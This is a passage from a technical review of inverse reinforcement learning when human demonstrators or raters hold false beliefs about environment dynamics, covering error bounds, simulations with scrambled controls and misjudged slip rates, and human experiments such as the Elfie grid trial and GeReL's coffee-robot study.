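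A narrow reward class can turn a small false term into a large error in a parameter. Suppose a person believes the chance of falling from a cliff path is 1.1% when it is actually 0.1%, and the true penalty for a fall is 100. The false term is only −1. But if the learner can adjust only the fall penalty, the ratio rule gives an inferred penalty of 1,100, which is 11 times too high. Theorem 3 accounts for this through c. In a one-off choice, c is at most a quarter of the squared chance of a fall, or 0.00000025 here, so the factor 2/c is at least 8 million. This case meets Hong and colleagues' conditions over any limited range of fall penalties, and the person's belief is wrong by one percentage point. A large error in the inferred reward can therefore occur without an adversarial construction or enormous rewards that happen to cancel out.

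The same inference may be nearly harmless by the STARC distance in the original environment, where it changes the value of the cliff path by 1. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't bound performance in an unknown new environment, because some environments would magnify any small disagreement between rewards. They therefore measure the distance between parameters instead. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Their objection is strongest when the person is nearly indifferent, and weaker when the only unknown is the value of a goal everyone agrees is worth having.

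Theorem 3 also gives no limit on the error when the reward is ambiguous, as with the fall cost and the edge penalty that explained the same detour, because the log-probability is then flat in one direction and c is zero. Skalse and Abate allow for ambiguity from the start. This makes their analysis more realistic, but their negative result on transfer therefore partly reflects ambiguity that would exist without any false belief.

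Theorem 3 averages over possible records and the states a person visits, not over people or false beliefs, so it doesn't show how often a typical mistake leads to a serious error. Skalse and Abate suggest studying this by choosing a set that contains most of the reward functions people are likely to have and checking whether the learner is robust within it, but they don't do so for misjudged dynamics. Traders whose huge gains and losses almost exactly cancel are presumably rare, but very bad outcomes with very small probabilities, such as house fires and fatal accidents, are a normal part of life. Misjudging one of these probabilities by one percentage point can make the learner infer that the person dislikes the outcome many times more than they do.

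## Simulations with demonstrators whose false beliefs are known

The worst error that the theorems allow a false belief to cause is much larger than the error it usually causes. Researchers can measure the error directly in a simulation. They choose a reward function and a false belief, compute how someone with both would act, give those actions to a reward learner, and compare the inferred reward with the original.

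Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why they simulated demonstrators instead of using people. Researchers can't assign someone a bias, because people already have a mixture of them, some not yet discovered. Researchers also have no independent way to know what someone wants. They could ask, but a wrong assumption about the person's biases would distort how they interpret the answers too.

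### Estimating the belief before the reward

Reddy and colleagues simulated users who misunderstand their controls on a 7-by-7 grid. Each of four buttons always moves the user one square. The user gets a large bonus for reaching a target, a large penalty for leaving the grid, and some reward for moving closer to the target. But the user is wrong about which button does what, so the "left" button might really move them down. One user has the same confusion everywhere, while another's depends on location, so "left" might move them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. Any of the 49 squares can be the target, giving 49 tasks.

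Their method has two stages. It first estimates the internal dynamics T_H from tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows, then uses T_H in maximum causal entropy IRL to infer rewards on new tasks. They call the algorithm for the first stage inverse soft Q-learning. It works as follows:

1. Record states and actions on several tasks with known rewards. In the grid, Reddy and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations per task.
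2. Set up a separate table of Q-values for each task, and a single table of believed transition probabilities T_H for all the tasks.
3. Calculate how probable each task's Q-values make the recorded actions.
4. Calculate how far each Q-value is from the one that T_H and the known reward imply:

δᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − Σ T_H(s′|s,a) [Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

5. Adjust all the tables together to minimise

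−Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s,a)²

The log term measures how well the Q-values fit the recorded actions. The δ term applies to every state and action, and keeps the Q-values close to those of someone with those beliefs and that goal. Since the rewards are known, only T_H can explain why the user presses the wrong buttons.

The constant ρ sets how strictly the algorithm enforces the soft Bellman equation. A conference reviewer objected to Reddy and colleagues calling this a constraint, because the penalty is a second objective. The algorithm can allow some inconsistency between the Q-values and the beliefs if that makes the recorded actions more probable.

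### Why one known task is not enough

In the nine-square corridor, a person with swapped buttons who wants to reach the right end keeps pressing left. The correct explanation is that they think this button moves them one square to the right. But the learner could also suppose they think it takes them straight to the right end from anywhere. Reddy and colleagues describe a more extreme version of this problem, in which the inferred belief is that every action leads to the best possible next state for the training task. (Taken literally, that belief would make all the buttons equally good and predict random presses. A version that fits the record would send only the favoured button to the goal.)

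A second task with the goal at the left end doesn't help much, because the person now presses right, which the learner can attribute to a belief that the right button jumps to the left end. A third task with the goal at square 2 rules out the jumps. Someone at square 0 who believed in the jumps would see no way to reach square 2 and no reason to favour either button, but this person reliably presses left.

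One task can reveal little about beliefs in the 7-by-7 grid, because a policy contains far fewer independent numbers than an unrestricted belief. With four buttons, a policy contains 49 × 3 = 147. An unrestricted belief assigns probabilities to 49 next squares for each of the 196 combinations of square and button, so it contains 196 × 48 = 9,408.

Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the belief with what they call an action intent prior:

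T_H(s′|s,a) = Σ_b T(s′|s,b) f(b|s,a)

Here f(b|s,a) is the probability that a person pressing a in state s expects the effect of b. The person can be wrong about which action produces an effect, but can't expect an outcome that no available action produces. This restriction rules out the jumps in the corridor, where no button moves anyone more than one square. In the 7-by-7 grid, it reduces the belief to 588 independent numbers, the same number that four tasks could supply.

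Even with this restriction, the model can represent some false beliefs besides confusion about which button does what. Suppose a step along a cliff carries a 1% chance of a fall and the person thinks it is 10%. If stepping off the edge is also a possible action, the model can represent this belief by making an ordinary step act like stepping off about 9% of the time. It can't represent the belief that a painted door opens, unless another action really leads through the wall.

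In the simulations, the estimated beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. A confusion that was the same everywhere was much easier to learn than one that changed with location. The action intent prior improved accuracy for the first user in some cases, but its effect varied for the second.

### Comparing three learners

For the reward test, Reddy and colleagues used the consistently scrambled buttons and had the learner infer a separate reward for each square. They then optimised a policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it earned. Maximum causal entropy IRL with the true dynamics failed to learn useful rewards, while the two-stage method learned accurate ones. A learner that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than random but much worse than the two-stage method.

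True reward earned is a sensible measure of harm, but it doesn't reveal every error in the inferred reward. A learner that inferred a penalty of 1,000 for falling, when the true penalty was 100, would earn just as much true reward on a map where both penalties favoured the same route. Giving standard IRL a separate reward for each button in each square might not have improved its results, since a planner using that reward could have pressed the same wrong buttons as the user.

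The joint learner was a variant of Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD), which Herman and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. SERD can estimate a reward function, the demonstrator's believed dynamics and the true dynamics together. It maximises

Σ log π(a|s; R, T_H) + Σ log T(s′|s,a)

where the sums cover the recorded steps. At each iteration, the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations for its current estimates, works out how small changes in the rewards and transition probabilities would alter the policy, and moves all the estimates in the direction that makes the record more probable.

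In their tests, Herman and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, so T_H and T were the same. Under that assumption, the demonstrator's choices provide evidence even about places never visited in the record. The demonstrator was a simulated traveller crossing terrain taken from satellite images, where moves succeeded 80% of the time in the open and 30% in forest. SERD estimated both the dynamics and the policy more accurately than the methods it was compared with, especially from small records. If the traveller avoids the forest, the learner can infer that the forest may be hard to cross, even with few recorded attempts. But if the traveller wrongly thought the forest was impassable, the same inference would pull the learner's estimate of the forest's true dynamics towards that false belief.

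If T_H can differ from T, SERD loses this source of information. The recorded next states still help to estimate T, but only the choices are evidence about R and T_H. When someone presses left and moves left, the learner can't distinguish wanting to go left from wanting to go right and confusing the buttons. Reddy and colleagues connect the joint learner's poor result with a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about how hard it is to infer both a person's rationality and their rewards from behaviour.

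The comparison is therefore mainly evidence for the value of tasks with known goals, which only the two-stage method had. One reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper thought it unfair to assume a severe false belief and then fault standard IRL for not handling it. The reviewer asked for a comparison with joint learning, which the published paper includes, and for results when the belief is only slightly wrong. The reward test doesn't cover that case, because it uses only scrambled buttons.

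Another reviewer asked how the demonstrations were collected, because a user who saw where each press took them should have noticed that the buttons were scrambled. The simulated users don't learn, so they can repeat the same mistake for 1,000 demonstrations per task. The reviewer also questioned how often anyone would need the method for reward inference, since it requires a person who will demonstrate several known tasks and still has seriously wrong beliefs about how to do them.

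### A user who ignores inertia

The first stage of the two-stage method also worked in a task with continuous movement. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user who moves a point around a square one unit wide to reach a target with a radius of 0.02. Each key press changes the point's velocity by 0.01 per step, but the user thinks that each press moves the point by 0.01 and that the point then stops.

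This small misunderstanding has a large effect. If the point starts at rest 0.32 from the target and the user keeps pressing towards it, the point eventually moves from 0.04 short of the target to 0.04 beyond it in a single step. Even if the user immediately reverses, the point takes about eight more steps to stop. In the simulations, the user's paths swung around the target or left the square.

The algorithm correctly inferred from 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks that the user believed they controlled velocity directly, without inertia. It represented the belief with eight numbers, which could represent the user's actual belief. The experiment tested whether the algorithm could recover the belief and use it to assist the user, but it didn't test reward inference.

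### From slight to severe misjudgement

Hong and colleagues varied the size of the false belief. They used three versions of the lava grid described earlier, A, B and C. Each was 8 squares by 4, and the waypoint, worth 1, was in a different place in each version. The demonstrator always underestimated the 30% slip rate. As the believed slip rate fell towards zero, the demonstrator increasingly ignored a nearby, safe waypoint and took a dangerous route to the goal. The learner knew the true slip rate and had to infer the value of the goal.

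For these grids, Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often the demonstrator would visit each square, so the results contain no sampling error from a limited number of demonstrations. The policy divergence rose less than proportionally with the size of the false belief. The error in the inferred goal value also rose less than proportionally with the policy divergence, and small divergences went with small errors.

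The same misjudgement of the slip rate had different effects in the three grids. As the believed rate moved away from the true one, reward error and policy divergence both rose fastest in grid A. Hong and colleagues conclude that the divergence predicts the reward error better than the size of the false belief. This makes sense, since a belief matters only through the choices it changes. But calculating the divergence requires the true reward, so a learner can't use it to check the reward it infers.

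The flattening of the reward error agrees with Theorem 3, which bounds the squared error in proportion to the divergence. The cap of 4 on the inferred goal value may also have contributed, since the true value was 3. Under the ratio rule for a one-off choice, the inferred value for a route with two dangerous moves reaches the cap when the demonstrator thinks that 19% of dangerous moves go wrong, instead of the true 30%. With five dangerous moves, it reaches the cap when the demonstrator thinks the rate is 26%. More optimistic beliefs would produce the same measured error, although the error would keep growing without the cap.

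The paper's myopic demonstrators, who discounted future rewards too heavily, tended to stop at the waypoint. A learner that doesn't account for this myopia would tend to undervalue the goal, whereas a demonstrator who underestimates the chance of slipping makes the goal seem worth too much. A demonstrator with both biases could therefore lead the learner to roughly the right value by accident, but the simulations gave each demonstrator only one.

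In the lander simulation, the pilot misjudged the sideways thrust and landed short of the pad. The learner assumed that the pilot knew the controls, so it could explain a miss only by inferring a different pad position. Hong and colleagues repeated this for three pad positions, with ten samples of 10,000 observations for each position, and again found that small policy divergences coincided with small errors in the inferred reward.

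In the simulations, policy divergence and reward error were similarly related for pilots who had not finished learning to fly, so the relation doesn't reveal whether a pilot has a false belief or lacks practice. A better model of thrust would help correct the error for a pilot with a false belief, but not necessarily for one who lacks practice.

### When the learner knows about the bias

Chan and colleagues compared learners that knew about a demonstrator's bias with learners that didn't. They randomly generated 20 decision processes, each with ten states and two actions. The demonstrator had one of 64 possible reward functions, and the learner used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each from up to 30 recorded steps. The learner's score was its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and a learner that gave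 all 64 functions the same probability would score 4.16.

Two of the biases they studied were false beliefs about dynamics. In the illusion of control, the demonstrator raises each transition probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, on an icy grid, a move might go in the intended direction 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. With n = 2, the demonstrator thinks the intended move happens about 97% of the time. With n = 0.1, the demonstrator puts it at only 38% and so underestimates their control.

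Optimists exaggerate the chances of outcomes they value, and pessimists exaggerate the chances of bad ones. Their beliefs therefore change with their goals. An optimist who wants to go left thinks slips tend to go left, but would think they tend to go right if the goal were on the right. This would be a problem for the two-stage method of Reddy and colleagues, which assumes that a demonstrator holds the same beliefs in every task.

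Chan and colleagues found that, across the biases they studied, treating a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. This can happen when the learner becomes confident in the wrong reward function. If it gives the true one a probability of only 0.1%, for example, its log loss is 6.9. A planner might still do well, since a wrong reward function can lead to good actions.

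A learner given the demonstrator's exact bias often did better than it could have with a perfectly rational demonstrator. With 30-step records, optimism at its most informative setting gave the best results, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1. One of the paper's examples shows how a false belief can help. A rational demonstrator beside a hole in the ice moves away from it whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals which one it is.

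This advantage is partly due to the comparison with perfectly rational demonstrators, who always pick the best action, so the learner sees the same choice whether that action is slightly or much better. Boltzmann-rational demonstrators reveal more because they choose the worse action less often as the difference grows. They were also more informative than perfectly rational demonstrators, though the best settings of the two false beliefs gave still better results.

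In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. This is encouraging for false beliefs about dynamics, because it may be easier to know that someone overestimates their control than to know by how much. However, Chan and colleagues caution that a learner needs a precise model to gain the extra information that a biased demonstrator can provide.

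### Options the demonstrator never considered

Failing to notice an option is different from misjudging what it leads to. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied learners that are wrong about which options a person considers. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

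Freedman and colleagues simulated choices between routes on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person chose the best route from one set, while the learner assumed they had chosen from another. For each type of mismatch, the researchers tested 24 randomly chosen pairs of sets. They measured regret, or how much less true reward the learner's plan earned than the plan of a learner with the correct set. The median regret was zero for every type, but the mean varied considerably between types.

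Regret was highest when the person overlooked the best route and also considered routes that the learner left out. Suppose a person overlooks a much shorter route through a door and takes a corridor because it is shorter than a staircase. If the learner assumes the choice was between the corridor and the door, it will infer that the person prefers longer routes, the opposite of the truth. Such a complete reversal would be less likely without the staircase. In the simulations, the largest regret in this case was about ten times the largest regret when the person only overlooked the best route.

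Freedman and colleagues also prove that some of these mistakes cancel on average. This requires that the person would choose the same route from either set, and that the learner is as likely to have the smaller set as the larger one. The second condition seems doubtful for a learner with a complete map, since it will mostly assume that people are choosing from too large a set.

One case was constructed to resemble a plausible human bias. The demonstrator wrongly thought a demonstration had to end at the goal, so they demonstrated a long route through lava. The best available route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The learner assumed that the demonstrator had considered and rejected this better route, and its regret was 0.666, a third of the reward for reaching the goal.

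Freedman and colleagues point out that a learner can detect its mistake if the person chooses something outside the set of options it assumed, and can then switch to a safe default. A false belief about dynamics may not be detectable this way. For example, a person who walks round by the corridor takes only steps that the learner's model allows.

### Later methods

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn demonstrators' biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit of this over assuming Boltzmann rationality as very limited. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) obtained better results without modelling the demonstrator. It trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. The network turns several recorded paths into a compact description of the task, which it uses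 to predict the reward in any state.

This method does not need to estimate T_H. If everyone in the training data exaggerates the danger of cliffs, the network can learn that a detour round a cliff is weak evidence that someone likes long walks. Schwarzer and colleagues report near-ceiling performance on Shah and colleagues' benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor.

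Like the two-stage method, this method needs behaviour with known rewards, and the demonstrators it is applied to must behave like those in the training data. A network trained on people who exaggerate the danger of cliffs would infer the wrong reward for someone who has correct beliefs and likes long walks. Learning about a new group of people would require more examples with known rewards.

Other recent work allows for imperfect demonstrators but does not address this problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the objective, or who choose more or less randomly than the learner assumes. It proves that the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs, provided that a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour. A false belief with a small effect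 on the inferred reward might meet this condition, but a belief that swaps the buttons' effects would not.

### What researchers have to invent

Researchers chose the false beliefs of these simulated demonstrators, so the results can't show how common such beliefs are or how wrong they tend to be. Scrambled buttons are a severe error that most people would soon notice, while a demonstrator who believes that 25% of moves go wrong instead of 30% might never find out. An average over the tested beliefs wouldn't be a reliable estimate of the average error for real people unless the researcher also knew how often people hold each belief.

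A simulation cannot test whether people act on their beliefs the way the model assumes. Reddy and colleagues built their grid users to choose near-optimally under T_H, and their learner assumed the same kind of choice rule. Good results show that the algorithm can recover a belief when that assumption is correct. If a real person follows a habit or copies somebody else, the algorithm may instead infer a belief the person doesn't hold because it makes the behaviour look sensible.

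The simulated users are also certain of their false beliefs about the controls, whereas a real person may have doubts. Someone who suspects that two buttons are swapped might press one just to find out. A learner that treats every press as an attempt to reach the goal would misread that press, even if it had a perfect estimate of what the person thought was most likely to happen.

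## Experiments that change what people believe

Simulated demonstrators act on false beliefs because researchers program them to. To test whether people do the same, researchers can give two groups the same goal, change what one group believes about the environment, and compare their behaviour. If the groups behave alike, the distortion formula doesn't describe how people act, even if its algebra is correct. Three research teams have run experiments roughly like this, but their participants judged or edited an agent's behaviour instead of acting themselves, so the results bear most directly on learners that use human feedback.

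### Stable ground or slippery ground

Shaheen and colleagues analysed a randomised trial with 211 participants. Each participant planned walks for a cartoon elf, Elfie, who had to fetch a cookie from the other end of a 6-by-12 grid without falling into any of its 12 to 25 holes. The researchers made 20 maps and worked out the best route on each under two sets of dynamics. Elfie always lands where she steps on stable ground, but on slippery ground she has a one-in-three chance of sliding into a hole from any tile next to it. They chose maps on which the two best routes share the first three steps and then separate widely.

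This is a far bigger difference in belief than in the hand-worked cliff example, where the person feared a 10% chance of falling over the whole route. With the same penalties as in that example, a single slippery tile has an expected penalty of about 33, and three in a row would send Elfie into a hole about 70% of the time. Someone who believed they were playing the slippery version should accept almost any detour the map allows.

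The researchers showed everyone pictures of two landscapes, dry yellow grass and ice with snow, and randomly assigned each person to one. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on two plans, one beside the holes and one well clear of them, and drew some routes themselves. The ratings and routes gave a baseline for each person's beliefs and behaviour. The researchers then gave each person one of two messages with new information, again chosen at random. One told participants to relax, because the ground was stable and cliff edges were "completely safe". The other opened with "BE CAREFUL!" and described "extremely slippery tiles that slope towards the cliffs". Both said that tiles away from the cliffs were always safe. Participants then rated the two plans again and played three games in random order.

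Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. If they had watched her cross the ice without slipping, their beliefs would have changed partway through the games, by amounts the researchers could not control. Participants had to answer two questions to show they understood that they would only be planning, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed three times.

In the comparison game, participants chose between two routes, one generated for stable ground and one for slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a computer-drawn route. In the intervention game, a variation on switching a robot off, they placed up to five obstacles, and Elfie's route stayed the same up to the obstacle and was replanned from there. In the last two games, three of the five starting routes did not suit the landscape, to stop participants from accepting every route.

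Every answer ended up as a route, so the researchers could score all three games in the same way:

score = (distance from the stable route + 125 − distance from the slippery route) / 2

The distance measure is dynamic time warping, which can compare paths of different lengths. The constant 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. Higher scores mean more caution. For example, someone whose routes were on average 100 from the stable route and 20 from the slippery one would score 102.5, while someone with those distances reversed would score 22.5.

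### How much of the effect passed through the belief

The message shifted these scores by about one standard deviation on each landscape. Shaheen and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the shift passed through the belief about slipping, with the second rating of the plan beside the holes as the mediator. They used one regression to estimate how far the message moved that rating, and another to estimate how feedback varied with the rating among people who had read the same message. The product of the two estimates is the indirect effect, and the rest of the message's effect is the direct effect. To calculate intervals, the researchers drew 20,000 pairs of values from the uncertainty around the two estimates and multiplied each pair.

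| Effect, in standard deviations | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring message on slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Slip rating on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |
| Indirect and direct effects added | −1.068 | −0.989 |

The negative signs mean that the reassuring message produced lower slip ratings and less cautious feedback than the warning did. Both intervals for the indirect effect exclude zero, and both direct effects are statistically significant (p = 0.021 on grass and below 0.001 on ice). The change in slip ratings accounts for a little over half of the total shift in feedback on grass and about a third on ice. The message moved ratings less on ice, perhaps because it is hard to persuade people that nobody will slip there.

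The total shift is the most reliable of these figures. Participants were randomly assigned to messages, so the message caused the difference in feedback. The split between indirect and direct effects is less reliable because the ratings were not randomly assigned. For example, participants who are nervous by temperament might rate slips as more likely and also choose longer routes whatever they think of the tiles. Randomisation spreads these people evenly between the two messages but not between high and low ratings, so their nervousness would inflate the indirect effect. The baseline measures correct for some of this, though probably not all.

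Noise in the rating works in the other direction. A single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of a belief. If 30% of the variation in ratings among people with the same message were noise, the true slope on grass would be about 0.64 instead of 0.448. The indirect effect would then be about −0.85, leaving only −0.22 for the direct effect. The question also covered only part of the belief, namely how likely Elfie was to slip. The warning added that the tiles slope towards the cliffs, which makes a slip more likely to end in a fall, and a participant could take that into account without changing the rating.

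Compliance may explain some of the direct effect, because participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Shaheen and colleagues anticipated this and wrote the messages as descriptions of the ground instead of orders such as "choose the longer path". This helps, but "BE CAREFUL!" and "Relax" are still orders. Compliance could also affect the indirect effect, since someone who has just read that cliff edges are dangerous may repeat it in the rating to show that they were paying attention.

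The tone of the messages also makes it less certain that the goal stayed fixed. The researchers gave everyone the same goal throughout, to reach the cookie and avoid the holes, but they did not ask afterwards how bad participants thought a fall would be. If the warning made people dread a fall more without changing how likely they thought one was, it changed something closer to a preference than to a belief. Shaheen and colleagues raise a different possibility, which they did not test, that planning is harder on dangerous ground and that this difficulty affected the feedback.

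### What the trial leaves out

Shaheen and colleagues conclude that switching from one kind of feedback to another would not remove the problem. They found no evidence that the effect of the message or the rating differed between the three games (every p-value was at least 0.428 on grass and 0.120 on ice). This does not show that the effects are equal, and the games are fairly similar, since each involves a route on a map and the same kind of score.

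They also call the relationship "invariant across visual contexts", which is too strong. The indirect effect was 0.267 larger on grass than on ice, with an interval from 0.641 larger to 0.102 smaller. If the estimate for ice is right, the effect on grass could be nearly three times as large.

The trial provides little information about demonstrations, the kind of evidence that IRL normally uses. Participants drew routes from scratch again after reading the message, but always as the last game, so the researchers discarded those routes to avoid order effects. They had some reason to worry about order, because feedback on ice was 0.168 standard deviations less cautious in the third game than in the first, although nobody had seen anything happen to Elfie in between.

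About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, their average age was 20, and 97% had some connection with Arizona State University. A student sample is probably good enough to show that beliefs affect feedback at all, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect among, say, professional drivers, who know more about the dynamics and have firmer views about the risks. The effect size is also hard to generalize because the messages were so blunt. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulation was drastic and the grid simple, and that real misconceptions may be subtler. They expect the result to carry over to more complex settings, but leave testing this to future work.

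They reply more fully to the objection that people normally see what happens. A cautious user could stop the agent from ever trying the action that would reveal the true dynamics, and they cite Paul Slovic's research on risk for the claim that beliefs often resist contrary evidence. As in the cliff example, the argument is more convincing when people exaggerate a danger than when they underestimate it.

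The participants' beliefs were not strictly false, because Elfie never walked and so neither message was true or false. The trial shows that feedback depends on what people believe. Applying this result to false beliefs requires the reasonable assumption that people act on them in the same way as on true ones. Shaheen and colleagues also did not train a reward learner on the feedback, and a score in standard deviations can't be put into the ratio rule, so we can't tell from the trial how large a dislike of edges a learner would have inferred.

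### Doubts about the driver

People who rate an agent also have beliefs about how well it will act. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* includes an experiment that changed those beliefs with driving videos. One group saw safe driving, another saw unsafe driving, and a third served as a control. The researchers then compared the preferences each group expressed. They recruited 259 people and analysed data from 138.

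Preferences differed between the groups that had seen safe and unsafe driving (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance that they score lower. Ignoring ties, 0.31 means those chances are about 66% and 34%. A shift of one standard deviation, as in the elf trial, would give a delta of about 0.5 if the scores were normally distributed, so the videos seem to have had a smaller effect than the written messages.

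The experiment supports the claim that beliefs about an agent's ability affect preferences. But because neither group differed significantly from the control group, it doesn't show whether the safe videos raised people's confidence, the unsafe ones lowered it, or both. The analysis also leaves out almost half of the people recruited. If the videos affected who dropped out or failed a check, the remaining groups may have differed in other ways too.

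A belief about the driver differs slightly from a belief about dynamics, because someone can know exactly how a car responds to the steering wheel and still expect the agent to steer it badly. In the distortion formula, the transition probabilities would then be correct, but the continuation value would differ because the rater expects worse decisions after the clip ends. The resulting error has the same form as one caused by a false belief about dynamics, as in the earlier case of the rater who doubted the agent's driving near a cliff. Shaheen and colleagues regard this experiment as the closest to their own and draw much the same distinction.

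The doubts may also be justified. In simulations on a cliff grid, Dandekar and colleagues found that raters often do harm by assuming the agent will act optimally, because they then favour paths the agent can't follow safely. So a learner shouldn't treat every low opinion of an agent as a mistake. Like Shaheen and colleagues, they did not train a learner on the labels people gave in the experiment.

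### A method that infers the belief from ratings

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, gave people's feedback to reward learners. Their method, GeReL, infers a person's reward function and believed dynamics together. The robot generates random demonstrations, a person rates each one, and the learner searches for a reward and belief that together would produce those ratings.

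For any such combination, GeReL calculates the soft policy that the person would expect the robot to follow. It then predicts the rating of a demonstration with n steps as

rating = top rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

which multiplies the top rating by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person would have given to the robot's actions. Suppose the top rating is 5 and the robot takes three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The predicted rating is 2.2, so one surprising move costs the robot a lot.

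The reward is a weighted sum of features. GeReL represents uncertainty about the weights with a bell-shaped distribution, and about each set of believed transition probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities that add up to 1. Applying Bayes' rule exactly would be too complicated, so GeReL uses variational inference. It draws samples of rewards and beliefs, checks how well each sample predicts the ratings, and shifts the distributions closer to the exact answer. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize.

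The rating formula includes the robot's actions but not their results, so a spilled drink lowers the predicted rating only if it makes the robot's later actions look less sensible. Real people presumably give a robot a lower rating for the spill itself.

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a 7-by-7 grid with simulated raters. One was the rater who swapped the "up" and "down" commands, whose preferences standard learners had reversed. Another was wrong about all four commands, believing for instance that "up" moves the robot left and "left" moves it up. The table shows how far each learner's estimates were from the truth.

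| Learner | Reward error: swapped | Reward error: rotated | Belief error: swapped | Belief error: rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Variant of SERD | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with beliefs fixed at the true dynamics | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

GeReL recovered the belief almost exactly, but its reward error was still about half that of the learners that assumed the agent's beliefs were correct. The variant of SERD, which also estimates beliefs and rewards together, got the direction of the preferences right but was less accurate. Gong and Zhang attribute this to the soft Bellman equation, which smooths out differences in value.

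Joint estimation did much better here than in the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, probably in part because the reward class was simpler. Their learner had a separate reward for each of 49 squares, whereas here the reward depended only on closeness to two corners, which leaves fewer ways to explain a false belief as a preference. The simulated people also rated demonstrations the way GeReL assumes.

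Gong and Zhang accept that having to learn the person's beliefs as well as the reward makes the ambiguity worse, but they dispute that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out their method. On their reading, its negative result applies when the learner doesn't know how a person turns beliefs and goals into behaviour, and GeReL assumes a particular rule for that. The reply is fair, but knowing the rule doesn't remove all the ambiguity. If the good corner is directly above the bad one, swapping the two corners' rewards has nearly the same effect on which actions look sensible as swapping "up" and "down". GeReL can then distinguish those explanations only through its prior assumptions and small differences in the ratings.

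### The coffee robot

In their user study, Gong and Zhang had people rate a robot that brings coffee from a cafe to someone's office. When it rains, the robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but it may then spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a plainer mobile robot, and both robots performed the same demonstrations. The researchers stipulated that the humanoid was less likely to spill.

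The researchers recruited 20 people for each robot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped those who answered in under three minutes or who failed a check by not giving the lowest rating to a robot that acted at random. That left 12 people per robot. Before seeing any demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The first asked how much more likely the robot was to spill the coffee while using an umbrella. Answers averaged 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the mobile robot (p = 0.047), the opposite of what the experiment stipulated. The second asked how much they cared about the robot getting wet, and answers averaged 3.67 for the humanoid and 2.83 for the mobile robot (p = 0.027).

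The robot's appearance changed the stated preference as well as the belief, so we can't attribute the difference in ratings to beliefs alone. The study tests whether a learner can separate two changes that happen together, which is arguably closer to what the learner would face in practice.

Participants then rated seven demonstrations, or eight according to Gong's thesis. GeReL inferred that the humanoid's raters expected more spills and cared more about wetness than the mobile robot's raters did, which matched the survey answers. The version of GeReL that assumed correct beliefs instead inferred that the humanoid's raters cared less about wetness.

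A made-up example shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose a spill carries a penalty of 10, and the true chance of one under an umbrella is 10% for the humanoid and 30% for the mobile robot, but people believe the reverse. The humanoid's raters assign a penalty of 4 to a wet robot, and the mobile robot's raters assign 3. In the rain, the first group values the umbrella at 4 − 3 = 1 and the second at 3 − 1 = 2. A learner that uses the true chances solves for the wetness penalty w, with w − 1 = 1 for the first group and w − 3 = 2 for the second. It infers penalties of 2 and 5, so the humanoid's raters seem to care less about wetness when they actually care more.

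"Opposite" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in the simulation. The learner reversed the order of the two groups, which doesn't mean it inferred that anyone wanted a wet robot. Gong and Zhang checked the inferred preference only against the answer to one survey question. GeReL got the direction of both differences right, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance, and the learner that assumed correct beliefs got one direction wrong, which would happen half the time by chance. With 12 people per group and p-values of 0.047 and 0.027 for the survey differences, a repeat of the study could easily come out differently. Gong and Zhang also did not run maximum entropy IRL on these ratings. They used the restricted version of GeReL instead, because the two had performed similarly in the simulation.

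### The experiment still to run

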